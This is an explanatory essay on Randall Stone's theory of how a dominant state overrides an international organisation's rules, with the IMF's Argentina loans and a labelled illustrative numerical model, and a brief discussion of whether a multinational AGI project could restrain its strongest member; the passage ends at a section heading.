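# What limits a dominant state's power to override the rules of an international organisation, and would those limits hold in a multinational AGI project?

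## What is a hegemonic override, and what is supposed to limit it?

A hegemonic override is an act by which the most powerful member of an international organisation, the hegemon or dominant state, sets aside the organisation's normal procedure to get the outcome it wants in a particular case. In most of the cases here, the dominant state is the United States. Overrides are part of informal governance, which the political scientist Randall Stone defined in *Informal governance in international organizations* (2013) as the regular influence of unwritten rules and shared expectations that alter or replace what a treaty provides. In Stone's theory, the dominant state holds back because it needs weaker members to cooperate. If overrides make membership not worth having, those members stop cooperating, and the organisation is then of little use to the dominant state.

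### A loan to Argentina

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial crisis. It has 191 members, whose votes depend mainly on their quotas, the core sums they commit to the Fund. The United States has 16.49 percent of the votes, more than any other member, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025). Major policy decisions need 85 percent, so the United States can block them alone. A single loan needs only 50 percent. Under the formal rules, the United States therefore needs the votes of many other members to approve or block a loan.

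On 11 April 2025 the IMF's Executive Board, 25 directors who together represent all the members, approved a loan of $20 billion to Argentina. This was 479 percent of Argentina's quota, with $12 billion payable at once (IMF, 2025). About half of the directors had serious concerns, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Loan to Trump-friendly Argentina went against IMF board concerns* (2025), a Bloomberg story that relies largely on unnamed insiders. Argentina was already the Fund's biggest debtor by far. Its economy minister had asked for a little over 40 percent of the money up front, and the Fund gave 60 percent. The Argentine government announced the details at a press conference hours before the board voted. Some directors talked of abstaining, one insider said, but countries concluded that opposing the Fund's management and the United States would harm them too much. The acting US director,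 who had been abstaining on other decisions, supported this one.

It is hard to tell how much of this was American pressure. Another insider told Bloomberg they had seen no pressure from management, and the IMF's director for the region, Rodrigo Valdés, said that the board had evaluated the programme rigorously. There was also an ordinary economic case for the loan, since President Javier Milei's government had cut the deficit by the equivalent of five percent of GDP and brought monthly inflation below three percent.

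An earlier loan to Argentina, made in 2018, is better documented because the IMF's own evaluation office reviewed it. The loan was for $50 billion, the largest in the Fund's history at the time. de Las Casas and Pérez-Verdía (2024), in *The IMF's Exceptional Access Policy in the 2018 Stand-By Arrangement for Argentina*, reported significant political pressure from parts of the membership. Some of the staff they interviewed believed that management had decided to lend at the outset and worked out the justification afterwards. Yet the evaluators found no evidence that anyone had violated the policy on exceptionally large loans. They also judged its four criteria too vague, with too much room for discretion, and violations of such vague criteria are hard to prove. A broad range of G20 governments, not only the United States, backed the loan.

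### How a minority of the votes can steer a loan

In *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, Stone (2008) asked how the United States could hold a controlling interest in the IMF with 17 percent of the votes, its share at the time. Stone answered by comparing it to a minority shareholder, who can run a company if they make the effort and the other shareholders don't.

States that want to influence a loan try to do so before the board meets. The managing director, who heads the Fund and chairs the board, brings it finished proposals. Staff have already negotiated each loan with the borrowing government, so the directors cannot amend it, and they almost always approve it unanimously. Most directors have little chance to shape a loan earlier, because they take no part in the missions that negotiate loans, unless their own country is the borrower, and they do not see the confidential briefs that set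 how far the negotiators may go.

The United States had ways around this. Stone described how the US director routinely interviewed mission chiefs before and after their trips to Latin America, and how senior US Treasury officials involved themselves in the details of negotiations during the crises in Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and South Korea. Having the Fund's headquarters in Washington helps. Other members mostly allow this because their interests seldom conflict with American ones, although France and Britain have used their own influence on behalf of former colonies in Africa.

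### The terms

Formal rules are an organisation's written procedures, such as voting shares, vetoes and lending criteria. A state uses informal influence when it gets an outcome inside the organisation by going outside its normal channels, which has some drawbacks for that state. An override is a use of informal influence in which the dominant state sets aside the normal procedure to get the result it wants.

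Casting a veto is not an override, because the rules allow it. In 2023, for example, the IMF's governors approved an increase in quotas that cannot take effect without US participation, which Congress had still not authorised by December 2025. The US is holding up the increase for all members within the rules. Not every departure from the rules comes from a hegemon, either. Kleine, whose work Stone introduces, argues that governments in the European Union depart from their voting rules largely to accommodate one another's political troubles at home, and disputes that state power explains much of this.

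The 2025 Argentina loan is a borderline case of hegemonic override. The board did vote, and one insider said it had agreed to the early announcement. But if the other insiders are right, the directors lost any real chance to reject the loan.

A member state's outside option is what it would get if it left the organisation or never joined. Its participation constraint is the condition that it expects at least as much from membership, overrides included, as from its outside option. A member can lose badly in one case and still meet this condition if it expects to come out ahead over twenty years. Defection is any withdrawal of cooperation, whether by leaving, withholding money or compliance, or building an alternative. China built an alternative when it led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International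 Financial Institutions* (2026) lists China's dissatisfaction with its voting power at the older institutions among the likely motives. China has 26.4 percent of the votes in the new bank and has stayed in the IMF and the World Bank.

### Structural, formal and informal power

Stone separates three kinds of power that a state can have over an organisation.

Structural power comes from having an attractive outside option whose use would hurt the other members. For example, when the UN Security Council failed to support American policy in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq, the United States went around it. A state with structural power usually does not have to use it, and in Stone's view the skill lies in never being forced to. In early 2025 President Trump ordered a review of US participation in international bodies, including the IMF. The Buenos Aires Times reported that their leaders were looking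 for ways to show Trump that these bodies were useful when the Argentina loan came up, so nobody needed to make a threat.

Formal power consists of the votes, vetoes and committee seats that an organisation's rules assign. The American veto over major IMF decisions and a small country's share in electing a director are both examples. Stone argues that formal power determines what an organisation does in ordinary times.

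Informal power is the ability to get results outside the normal channels. When Argentina was nearing default in 2001, the US State Department and National Security Council pushed for the IMF to extend its loans, while the Treasury was at first reluctant. Powerful countries are better at using informal power because they know more, can reach decision-makers faster, and can count on other states to give way when those states' vital interests aren't at stake. But each use does them some harm, usually through bad publicity.

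American structural power varies widely between fields. In trade, the United States can often get more by bargaining with countries one at a time than by going through the World Trade Organization. Acting alone is harder in finance. Stone points out in *Controlling Institutions* (2011) that constitutional barriers generally keep the US government from responding to a foreign financial crisis as quickly or with as much money as the IMF can. The Federal Reserve did lend freely abroad in 2008 and 2009, particularly to Europe and South Korea, but the president does not control it. The United States therefore benefits from a working IMF and has something to lose by abusing its position there.

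### Why would the weak join, and why would the strong stay?

Some scholars regard international organisations as tools of powerful states and their voting rules as a pretence. Stone accepts much of the evidence for this but asks why weak states would then join, since they are free to stay out. An organisation that served only its strongest member would give weak states no reason to join, and without them it would be of little use to the strongest member.

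If the rules instead bound every state, a state with good alternatives outside the organisation could not credibly promise to obey a rule that would badly damage its interests, because everyone would know in advance that it could leave. Weak states can make such a promise credibly, because breaking it would leave them worse off.

In Stone's solution, the weaker members get a larger share of formal control in ordinary periods than their power would earn them, and the organisation follows its rules. In return, the dominant state takes temporary control when its interests are intense, and the others tolerate this because they want it to stay in the organisation. The arrangement is informal, and it fails if either side gets too little. The dominant state loses interest in the organisation if overrides are too difficult, but if they are too easy, it will use them routinely and the weaker members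 will do better elsewhere. A member can tolerate more overrides when it gains more in ordinary periods and has worse alternatives outside the organisation.

The history of IMF votes gives this some support. The American share of the votes is smaller than the American share of the world economy. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States chose to let its share fall to make room for new members, while taking care to keep its veto. That looks like a dominant state giving up formal control it doesn't need, but it also reduced what the United States had to pay, which could explain the choice by itself. The extra votes also haven't gone to every other member. China had 17.7 percent of world GDP in 2024 and has the largest gap of any member between its weight in the economy and its votes. The theory that weaker states get more formal control than their economic weight justifies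 therefore fits small countries better than a rising rival.

### Two meanings of legitimacy

An override can also cause an organisation to lose legitimacy, a term scholars use in two senses. *A theory of international organization* (2011), the chapter that sets out the book's general argument, defines an organisation as legitimate to the extent that states participate voluntarily. Most other scholars use legitimacy to mean a belief that the organisation has the right to rule. A government that holds this belief obeys partly because it thinks it ought to, and not only because of what it gains by obeying or fears from refusing.

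The participation test and the belief test can give different results. A finance minister who thinks the IMF is an arm of the US Treasury will go on borrowing from it if the country has no other lender. The Fund is then legitimate in that country by the participation test but not by the belief test. The reverse can happen when a government thinks well of an organisation but leaves because it has found something better.

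Stone wrote in 2011 that the IMF had lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world, yet the Fund began with 30 members and now has 191. Countries can keep their seats but participate less, by borrowing less or ignoring the advice that comes with the money. The Congressional Research Service warns of both where developing countries see institutions like the IMF as dominated by the United States or the West. The legitimacy cost of an override is therefore best understood as whatever the dominant state loses when others become less willing to join, stay, pay or comply. Governments' beliefs about the right to rule matter here only so far as they change what governments do.

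### Why the question arises for AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as people. A multinational AGI project would be one that several governments sponsor and oversee together. The research organisation Forethought has drafted a version, modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, in *An international project to develop AGI*. Its founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and also the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips.

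One member of that group, the United States, is far more powerful than the rest. *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, another version of the same plan, accepts that the project must visibly serve American interests to be politically feasible. It also suggests that the other countries could form a coalition to gain bargaining power and become a more meaningful check on the United States. The partners would therefore be joining an organisation built to suit its strongest member, and relying on something to stop that member from taking it over.

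Stone's trade depends on ordinary times, when the dominant state doesn't care very much about the outcome and the weaker members' votes count. The IMF has plenty of these, because most of its loans have little strategic importance to the United States. An AGI project might have very few. If nearly every important decision affected the dominant state's security, it would have intense interests at stake nearly all the time, and the weaker members' votes might almost never affect the outcome, even if their formal voting rights were generous.

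## How does the bargain between strong and weak members work, and when does it fail?

Stone models the bargain as a formal game in the third chapter of *Controlling Institutions*. The sequence here is reconstructed from the 2008 and 2013 articles, which give the argument in words. First, governments write the rules, and each state decides whether to join. Events then change what the dominant state wants, and it decides whether to override the rules. Finally, the other members respond.

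### From writing the rules to the members' response

Founders rarely write the dominant state's privileges into a treaty. Stone points out that powerful countries don't need this, because they will find ways to influence an organisation in their favour unless something stops them. But the founders can decide how difficult that will be.

Their main choice is what kind of authority to delegate. Judges must justify their rulings with legal reasoning, and a government that pressures them looks illegitimate, so the dispute panels of the World Trade Organization (WTO) are hard to manipulate. An executive with wide discretion, like the IMF's management, is much easier to influence. Legislatures fall in between. Their debates are open and the participants are governments, but a powerful state can still shape the agenda beforehand.

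The design of the IMF's Executive Board makes it easy for a powerful member to influence decisions. In a talk written up by the academic network PONARS Eurasia, Stone argued that the board is ineffective on purpose. About 100 representatives attend, so there is little confidentiality, and most of them have no authority from their governments to make decisions. This is another reason the United States acts before the board meets. States that dislike the result mostly abstain.

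Designers can also make influence harder to exert. Stone describes research by Morrison on the World Bank's grants to its poorest members. In the 1980s, poor countries with a seat on the bank's board had an informal privilege and got more than their share of this money. Their advantage shrank and eventually disappeared after the bank tied the grants to staff assessments of how well each country was performing. The United States and other donors had informally pressed for the change by linking their contributions to it.

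A state deciding whether to join has to judge the written rules and the likely overrides together. The members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, the loose grouping that replaced the Soviet Union, face this decision with each new treaty. They weigh the consequences of offending Russia against the danger that the treaty will increase Russia's power over them. Obydenkova and Libman, whose study Stone introduces, found that the most democratic members were the least willing to sign. Once the study controlled for democracy, the countries with the most energy independence and the most advanced market reforms were the most willing. Those countries needed Russia least, but a state that can easily leave risks less by joining.

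Most years are uneventful once the organisation is running. The IMF's big shareholders agree that it should promote financial stability, open markets and liberal economic reform. Stone argues that they disagree mainly about when to make exceptions. A crisis in a friendly country can suddenly make an exception very attractive to one of them. In an emergency, the Fund could raise more money than the US government's own aid agency, faster and without a vote in Congress. An assistant Treasury secretary under Ronald Reagan called the Fund "a convenient conduit for U.S. influence".

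The dominant state then weighs what it would gain from an override against what it would lose. Some of the loss doesn't depend on anyone else's reaction. If the IMF goes easy on strategically important borrowers, it will find it harder to insist on reforms in return for loans, and the United States wants those reforms too. The rest of the loss depends on the other members, who may accept the override as a rare exception or decide that the dominant state now controls the organisation, and cooperate less or leave. The dominant state has to guess how they will react before it acts.

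### Conditional delegation

Stone calls this arrangement conditional delegation, or "contingent delegation" in *A theory of international organization*. Members delegate policy to the organisation on the condition that the dominant state can take over when its core interests are at stake.

A state with good outside options cannot credibly promise to obey every rule, so the other members settle for a smaller promise. Political leaders face a similar problem within states. They promise rewards to gain supporters, but have much less reason to deliver them once in power. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, describes leaders' temptation to deny these costly debts.

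Under conditional delegation, the dominant state promises only to obey the rules unless breaking them is worth more to it than the trouble this causes. Other members can believe this promise because the dominant state would act this way anyway. In *Conclusions*, the last chapter of the book, Stone (2011) uses the term "equilibrium institutions". In an equilibrium, no member can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

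Trade agreements have a written version of the same device. An escape clause lets a country suspend a trade concession without breaking the agreement, provided it accepts a penalty. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's forerunner, a country that used the main escape clause had to negotiate compensation with the exporters it hurt or face equivalent retaliation. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) modelled two governments that first bargain over the penalty and then trade with each other over many periods. In each period, an unpredictable shock changes how hard domestic firms press for protection.

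In this model, the governments settle on a moderate penalty for using the escape clause. If the penalty were too low, they would use the clause all the time and the agreement would achieve little. If it were too high, a government hit by a severe shock would abandon the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach, because neither side is permanently bound by the initial division of gains.

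Their two countries are identical, though, and each accepts the other's use of the escape clause because it may want to use the clause itself one day. A small member of the IMF can't expect a turn at overriding the United States, so it needs some other reason to accept American overrides. In Stone's account, that reason is the extra formal control it gets in ordinary times.

### A worked example

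The following example is an illustration with made-up numbers, and is not Stone's own model. It has one dominant state and one weak member.

The weak member gets 10 in an ordinary year, −20 in a year with an override, and 4 a year if it stays outside. Let q be the chance of an override in any given year. On average the member gets 10(1 − q) − 20q = 10 − 30q a year. This is at least 4 only if q is 0.2 or less, so the member will accept an override in at most one year in five.

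The dominant state's gain from overriding varies from year to year, and every value between 0 and 40 is equally likely. It loses K when it overrides, so it overrides whenever the gain is greater than K. The chance of an override in a given year is q = (40 − K)/40. For q to be 0.2 or less, K must be at least 32.

The dominant state also has to find membership worthwhile. It gets 5 a year from the organisation whether or not it overrides. It overrides with probability (40 − K)/40, and when it does, the gain exceeds the cost by (40 − K)/2 on average. Overrides therefore add an average of (40 − K)²/80 a year. When K is 32, they add 0.8, which brings the total to 5.8. If the dominant state could get 5.5 a year outside the organisation, it would need at least 0.5 a year from overrides to make membership worthwhile, which requires K to be no more than about 33.7.

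The bargain works if K is between 32 and 33.7. Below 32, the weak member leaves because overrides are too frequent. Above 33.7, the dominant state leaves because overrides are too burdensome. A complete ban also fails, because if K were 40 or more, the dominant state would never override, would get 5 a year, and would do better outside. The weak member would most prefer a ban, but it would then have no organisation to belong to.

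This workable band moves when the outside options or the temptations change.

| Case | Lowest K at which the weak member stays | Highest K at which the dominant state stays | Workable K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 32 | 33.7 | 32 to 33.7 |
| Dominant state's outside option falls to 5.1 | 32 | 37.2 | 32 to 37.2 |
| Dominant state's outside option rises to 6 | 32 | 31.1 | none |
| Dominant state's is 6, weak member's falls to −5 | 20 | 31.1 | 20 to 31.1 |
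| Gains from overriding run from 0 to 60 | 48 | 52.3 | 48 to 52.3 |
| Gains run from 0 to 60, dominant state's outside option is 6 | 48 | 49.0 | 48 to 49.0 |

When the dominant state's outside option rises to 6, it needs 1 a year from overrides, so K can be at most about 31.1. The weak member still needs K to be at least 32. No value satisfies both, so the organisation breaks up even though neither side has behaved badly.

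The bargain becomes possible again if the weak member's outside option falls to −5, perhaps because a crisis has left it with no other lender. It will now accept an override every other year, and any K from 20 to about 31 works. But the weak member is worse off than before at every K in this range, averaging −5 a year at K = 20. An organisation can hold together because its weaker members have nowhere else to go, so their staying is poor evidence that it treats them well.

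Giving the weak member more formal control is a kinder way to rescue the bargain, and this exchange is at the centre of Stone's theory. Suppose the outside options are still worth 6 to the dominant state and 4 to the weak member, but more formal control raises what the weak member gets in an ordinary year from 10 to 12. The weak member will then accept an override one year in four, so K can be as low as 30. At K = 30 the dominant state gets 6.25 a year, which is 0.25 more than it could get outside. It can therefore give up as much as 0.25 a year to provide the weak member's extra 2 without doing worse than it would outside.

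The bargain only works if ordinary decisions matter much more to the weak member than to the dominant state, as they do at the IMF. If the dominant state lost 2 by giving the weak member the extra 2, it would leave.

### What the override cost is made of

K can be broken down as

K = c + p × V

Here c is the direct cost of an override, such as diplomatic effort and bad publicity, p is how much the override raises the chance that cooperation ends, and V is what that cooperation is worth to the dominant state. With c = 2, p = 0.5 and V = 60, K is 32, which is just enough to keep the weak member in.

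With the outside options at their starting values, the bargain holds only if p is between 0.50 and about 0.53. If p falls to 0.25, K drops to 17 and the dominant state overrides the rules in more than half of all years. If p rises to 0.6, K is 38 and the dominant state leaves. No group of governments can adjust its reactions this finely. An organisation with such a narrow range would probably fail sooner or later, so those that last presumably have a wider one.

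Concealment lowers K, because p is low for an override that the others never notice. A fall in V also lowers K. If V drops from 60 to 40, K falls to 22 and the dominant state overrides in 45 percent of years. V could fall in an AGI project if the dominant state came to think it would soon need its partners much less.

V = 60 is also hard to explain by the organisation alone. At K = 32 the dominant state gets 5.8 a year inside and 5.5 outside. At an interest rate of 5 percent, that difference of 0.3 a year, continued for ever, is worth 6 today. If V were 6, K would be 5, and the dominant state would override in seven years out of eight. Most of the 60 must therefore come from cooperation elsewhere, such as in alliances or other organisations, that an override would put at risk. The dominant state must also keep that cooperation if it simply resigns its membership, because otherwise it would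 lose far more by leaving than the example assumes.

A better outside option therefore weakens the bargain in two ways. It lowers the highest K that the dominant state will tolerate, and it lowers K itself by reducing what that state would lose if cooperation ended. The organisation by itself is least able to restrain the states that most need restraining.

### What Stone predicts

Stone expects the most informality where power is most unequal and where the leading state's interests are most volatile. Power is very unequal in the table's row with outside options of 6 and −5. In that row, the dominant state stays only if it can override the rules in at least 22 percent of years, and the weak member will accept overrides in up to 50 percent.

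Volatility makes the right to override more valuable. Suppose the gain from overriding can reach 60 instead of 40. At K = 48 the dominant state still overrides only one year in five, but the right to do so is worth 1.2 a year, up from 0.8. Even a dominant state with an outside option of 6 would now join, at a K of 48 or 49. But the cost of overriding, K, has to rise with the possible gain. If K stays at 32, the dominant state overrides in almost half of all years and the weak member leaves.

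Stone illustrates volatility with the European Union, where governance is more informal in security policy than in trade. He also uses the EU to illustrate a more even spread of power. If several states can manipulate the agenda, they can cooperate closely only under more open and more legal rules. European integration made little progress for many years, until the leading states accepted more formal rules in the Single European Act of 1986 and the Maastricht Treaty of 1991.

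Power has since spread to countries such as China, India and Brazil, so on this view we might expect international governance as a whole to have become more formal. Abbott and Biersteker, in *Informal Governance in World Politics*, observe that informal institutions have multiplied rapidly since the 1990s, and faster than formal ones. This doesn't directly contradict Stone's prediction, because they count institutions that are informal from the start, while Stone's prediction is about how far formal organisations depart from their own rules. But the growth of informal institutions does suggest that governments unhappy with a formal organisation have options besides reforming it.

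Lasting conflicts of interest instead limit how much authority states delegate. Stone thinks the danger that the strongest state will capture an organisation is greater than the danger many theories of delegation focus on, that its staff will escape governments' control. States therefore delegate broad powers only when they expect their long-term interests to be similar. The IMF can design the conditions of its loans because its main shareholders agree about economic policy. Conflicts over trade are permanent, so the WTO can only settle disputes about existing rules. EU governments likewise gave the Union only a limited role in foreign policy.

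In the numerical example, a lasting conflict would mean that the gain from overriding was never small. If that gain ranged from 20 to 60 and K were 32, the dominant state would override the rules in 70 percent of years.

The WTO does not fit neatly with Stone's view that formal rules generally exist to protect the weak. Developing countries fought against making its dispute procedure more legal because they expected that panels would rarely rule in their favour, and Stone says they were right. Legal rules can keep one great power from taking over an organisation's procedures while doing little to help a poor country with a complaint.

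Stone's theory also predicts that as American structural power falls, the United States will act with more restraint and formal rules will matter more. This is consistent with the example, in which a dominant state whose outside option has fallen will accept a higher K and has more to lose if cooperation ends. But a declining power may also be more tempted to use the influence it still has, which damages the organisation's legitimacy. Stone thought the legitimacy of both the IMF and the WTO had already suffered in this way.

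Kleine's work on EU legislation is the clearest challenge to this account, because she finds no sign that how much deference a state receives depends on its resources. Stone replies that she studied routine laws with fairly low stakes, and that power matters a great deal when critical German interests are involved, as in the eurozone bailouts. This may well be true, but the reply is useful only if one can say in advance which issues are high-stakes. Otherwise any case in which power seems not to matter can be called routine.

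### What the example leaves out

In the example, every override hurts the weak member. At the IMF, an override usually favours a borrower in trouble, which gets a larger loan or easier terms. Stone notes that the United States demands political concessions in return, but the borrower is still unlikely to object. The harm to everyone else is spread over a large membership, so each member loses little and can leave it to others to protest. Both effects make p lower than it would be with a single victim.

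Real members can also cooperate less without leaving, so the dominant state may lose cooperation gradually and not notice until much of it has gone.

This account of the bargain also leaves out the organisation's staff. Chwieroth, whose work Stone also introduces, found that the IMF made larger loans to countries whose top economic officials had trained in British and American economics departments, as most of its own staff had. Countries politically close to the United States also got larger loans. Some decisions that seem to show the dominant state's influence may therefore be ones the staff would have made without pressure.

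The largest gap in the example is that it assumes the value of p. At K = 32 the weak member is as well off inside as outside, so it loses nothing by leaving after an override. At K = 33 it averages 4.75 a year inside, against 4 outside. It would then do better to stay after an override, and a dominant state that knows this has little reason to fear that it will leave. This lowers p, which lowers K, and overrides become more frequent until the weak member again loses nothing by leaving. If members act only on this arithmetic, the threat of exit protects them only from doing worse than they would outside. They can hold out for more only if they have another reason to react, such as anger at home or a suspicion that many more overrides will follow.

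## Why do weak members stay when they expect to be overridden?

The worse off a weak member would be outside the organisation, the less its threat to leave protects it. In the worked example, this outside option was a fixed number, but in practice stronger states can change it. Sometimes they make non-members worse off simply by founding the organisation.

### Joining at a loss

In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber argues that some states join cooperative arrangements that leave them worse off than they were before anyone cooperated. They join because the states that benefit would go ahead without them, and being left out would be worse still. Gruber calls this ability to go ahead without the others "go-it-alone power". His main cases are European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement.

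Trade offers a simple example of how this could happen. Suppose a country sells most of its exports to two larger neighbours, on the same terms as other exporters. The neighbours then abolish tariffs between themselves, so the country's exporters have to compete with firms that pay no tariff. Its government might have preferred that nobody sign anything, but it can now only choose between joining on the neighbours' terms and losing sales.

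In the worked example, the weak member gets 10 in an ordinary year and −20 in a year with an override. Suppose it got 4 a year before the organisation existed, and would get −5 a year if the others went ahead without it. If the dominant state overrides the rules in 40 percent of years, the weak member averages −2 a year. It joins, and has good reason to stay, because −2 is better than −5. But it is 6 a year worse off than if nobody had founded the organisation.

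Stone's dominant state needs the weaker members, whereas many of Gruber's strong states would keep benefiting if the losers left. In Gruber's cases, the dominant state therefore risks little by overriding the rules, because the weak member is unlikely to leave and the dominant state would lose little if it did.

A superpower's ability to act outside the UN Security Council helps it reach agreements within the Council that other members would otherwise veto, according to a study by Voeten cited in Verdier (2015), *The dilemma of informal governance with outside option as solution*. Those members presumably prefer a resolution they dislike to the same action with no resolution.

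It is hard to prove that a particular member is worse off than it would have been if the others had never cooperated, because nobody can observe that alternative. Reviewers have also questioned how much Gruber's argument explains. In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance praised its insight into why states join institutions when balance-of-power thinking suggests they should not, but disagreed with Gruber about why states have become less inclined to band together against the strongest and why international institutions have grown in number and strength.

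### Participation as a measure of legitimacy

Gruber's argument is a problem for Stone's use of voluntary participation as the test of legitimacy. The weak member that averages −2 a year participates voluntarily, so the organisation is legitimate by Stone's test even though this member would abolish it if it could. If every state joins, that may be because all of them benefit or because the strong states have made the alternatives worse.

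Stone could reply that the definition is meant to explain how the dominant state behaves, and for this purpose it doesn't matter why the others cooperate. A government that can count on its partners has little reason to hold back, whatever they think of it. This seems right in the short run, but the partners' reasons affect how long they will keep cooperating. If a rival organisation opens, a member that gains a lot from the existing one will probably stay, but a member that stayed only because it had nowhere else to go may leave, or may keep its seat and start to rely on the rival.

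East Asian governments did something like this after the financial crisis of the late 1990s, when they set up the Chiang Mai Initiative to lend one another foreign currency. Lipscy (2011), in *US-Japan Cooperation on the Reform of International Organizations*, traces the initiative to a widespread sense that the IMF underrepresented Asian interests and had therefore imposed overly harsh conditions on the countries in crisis. These governments stayed in the IMF, so a count of its members would not have shown their dissatisfaction.

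### When threats to leave work

Whether dissatisfied members can do anything about being overridden depends partly on what the organisation does. *Renegotiating the World Order* (Lipscy, 2017) borrows from the economics of industry the idea that competition varies by market, and applies it to international organisations, which face more competition in some fields than in others. This competition affects how members bargain with each other, whereas competition between firms mainly affects prices and quality.

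Development aid is a competitive field because donors of any size, public or private, can provide it, alone or together. But one universal organisation has a big advantage in managing financial crises, because the lender has to monitor financial institutions around the world, find large sums at short notice, and take the blame for unpopular conditions.

When several organisations can do the same job, a dissatisfied member can credibly threaten to take its money elsewhere, and the organisation must adjust or lose members and importance. If only one organisation can do the job, the threat isn't credible, and the organisation can remain unchanged for decades despite its members' complaints. Lipscy applies this theory to many organisations, including the League of Nations and Intelsat, whose members renegotiated its founding terms.

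Japan's dealings with the World Bank and the IMF make a good test because the two organisations distribute votes under almost the same rules. In both, voting shares broadly follow a country's weight in the world economy, and any change needs a supermajority. The World Bank's shares are also supposed to follow the IMF's. Lipscy compared the two organisations in an earlier chapter, *Japan's Shifting Role in International Organizations*.

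In the early 1980s Japan began campaigning in both organisations to become the clear number two, with an unofficial target of about 8 percent of the shares. It also wanted more Japanese staff and more recognition for Asian ideas about development. Its officials threatened to withhold money if the organisations refused.

The World Bank had good reason to worry about its funding. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Cheapskates* (1986), Japan was paying almost 19 percent of the funding for the International Development Association (IDA), the part of the Bank that helps the poorest countries. Yet Japan's share in the Bank was only a fraction of a percentage point above West Germany's. Japan asked to raise its share by 3.2 percentage points, which would probably have reduced the 20 percent share that gave the United States a veto.

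By the late 1980s Japan had between 7 and 10 percent of the World Bank's shares, and its officials considered their main goal achieved. Its share of the IMF lagged behind. Lipscy argues that this was because Japan had other ways to give aid, such as its own aid programme and the regional development banks, but no good way to replace the IMF. If Japan had tried to rescue South Korea alone, for example, it would have had to lend without conditions or impose politically explosive ones on its neighbour.

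The difference looks smaller over a longer period. By 2023, Japan had been the IMF's second-largest shareholder for about three decades (The Japan Times, 2023), so it reached that position within a few years of its success at the World Bank. It held 6.5 percent of IMF quotas in 2023 (Kyodo News) and 6.88 percent of the votes in the World Bank's main lending arm in June 2026 (World Bank, *Japan* page). Quotas and votes are slightly different measures, but they are similar enough for the comparison to suggest that Japan's alternatives got it a larger share sooner, but not a much larger share permanently.

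Another possible explanation for the speed is that the World Bank regularly had to ask Japan for money, because donors to IDA renew their contributions every three years. A member with such leverage could use it even in an organisation with no competitors.

Japan was less successful at changing the World Bank's ideas. It persuaded the Bank to study why East Asia had grown rich, and the Bank published *The East Asian Miracle* in 1993. Wade's *Japan, the World Bank, and the Art of Paradigm Maintenance* describes the study as an attempted compromise that leaned heavily towards the Bank's established view.

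More recent evidence is mixed. In a working paper on the World Bank's 2025 shareholding review, Vestergaard and Wade found that reforms had changed voting power only slightly, and that even these changes had often eroded in later years. They partly blamed a rule that lets any shareholder veto the dilution of its own share. Their findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that competition makes the Bank adjust quickly. China led the creation of a new development bank, as Lipscy would expect a dissatisfied member to do if the old one doesn't adjust. Having somewhere else to go may therefore help a member without winning it any concessions.

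The IMF has been as rigid as Lipscy's theory predicts. China held 6.4 percent of its quotas in 2023, and Kyodo News reported that the existing formula would have raised this to 14.4 percent. The same formula would probably have dropped Japan to fourth place. Japan had once complained that its share didn't reflect its economy, but it now insisted on keeping the current proportions.

### Does the argument need a superpower?

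Verdier objects that Stone's account describes only one distribution of power, in which a single state can do well outside the organisation and the others can't. Verdier thinks the account doesn't generalise to countries that are not superpowers.

Verdier's own model has countries of similar power that cooperate without a binding agreement. A partner that cheats could exploit any of them, and none knows which partners are trustworthy. A treaty helps because negotiating and ratifying it takes effort, and a government that makes the effort shows that it is serious. Informal agreements are popular because they avoid that effort, so they provide no such evidence. Instead, a country can protect itself by dropping a partner that cheats and finding another. This can sustain informal cooperation if the temptation to cheat is mild and every country has other partners available.

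Verdier illustrates this with two centuries of security cooperation. Great powers used informal agreements more freely during the Concert of Europe and after the Cold War, when they could choose their partners, than in periods of rigid alliances.

In Stone's theory, the dominant state can make exceptions to the rules because it has an outside option, whereas in Verdier's model all members have outside options, which leads them to mostly follow the rules. Verdier's model may help to explain the rapid growth of informal institutions since the 1990s, which is outside the scope of Stone's theory. Forethought's plan for AGI is much closer to Stone's case because one member is far ahead of the rest.

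Many cases fall between a superpower and a group of equals. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London 2008) models how cooperation changes with the size of the leading state. In the model, the leading state decides which states to ask for help and how much effort to request. The others then choose whether to contribute to something that benefits everyone, including those who contribute nothing. If a contributor cheats, the leading state can stop all cooperation for a while as punishment.

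Every contributor makes the same effort and bears the same burden, but a small state's effort produces less, so small states drop out first when demands rise. It is also hard for the leading state to deter them by threatening to halt everything, because it would lose more by doing that than by letting one small state go.

In simulations by Stone and colleagues, larger leading states ask for more effort and get fewer contributors. They simulated 25 types of international system, with 2,000 randomly drawn sets of states for each. They fixed the combined size of the other states at 2 and varied the leading state's size from 0.65 to 1.

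| | Smallest leading state | Largest leading state |
|---|---|---|
| Many small states: effort demanded | 1.80 | 2.86 |
| Many small states: combined size of contributors | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Fewer, larger states: effort demanded | 5.04 | 7.40 |
| Fewer, larger states: combined size of contributors | 1.25 | 1.09 |

Cooperation therefore generally widens as a hegemon weakens, because it can no longer afford to ask for so much.

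This changes if the leading state can shut non-contributors out of the benefits. Exclusion also has a downside for the leading state, which the largest ones are the most willing to accept. When non-contributors are excluded, every state contributes, because it would otherwise get nothing. An organisation might therefore have wide membership because its leading state is fairly weak and undemanding, or because it is very strong and shuts out non-contributors. The second case resembles Gruber's argument but is less harsh, since every state that joins in this model does better than it would with no cooperation at all.

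The results depend on the rule that every country makes an equal effort. Stone and colleagues acknowledge that all countries would take part if the leading state could set a separate quota for each. Their model also fits the years after 1945 badly. The United States was then at its strongest, which the model implies should have made it prefer to exclude other states, but it built open trade and financial institutions instead. Stone and colleagues argue that the Soviet threat made it too dangerous to shut out allies. That is plausible, but their model does not include a rival power.

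### Responses short of leaving

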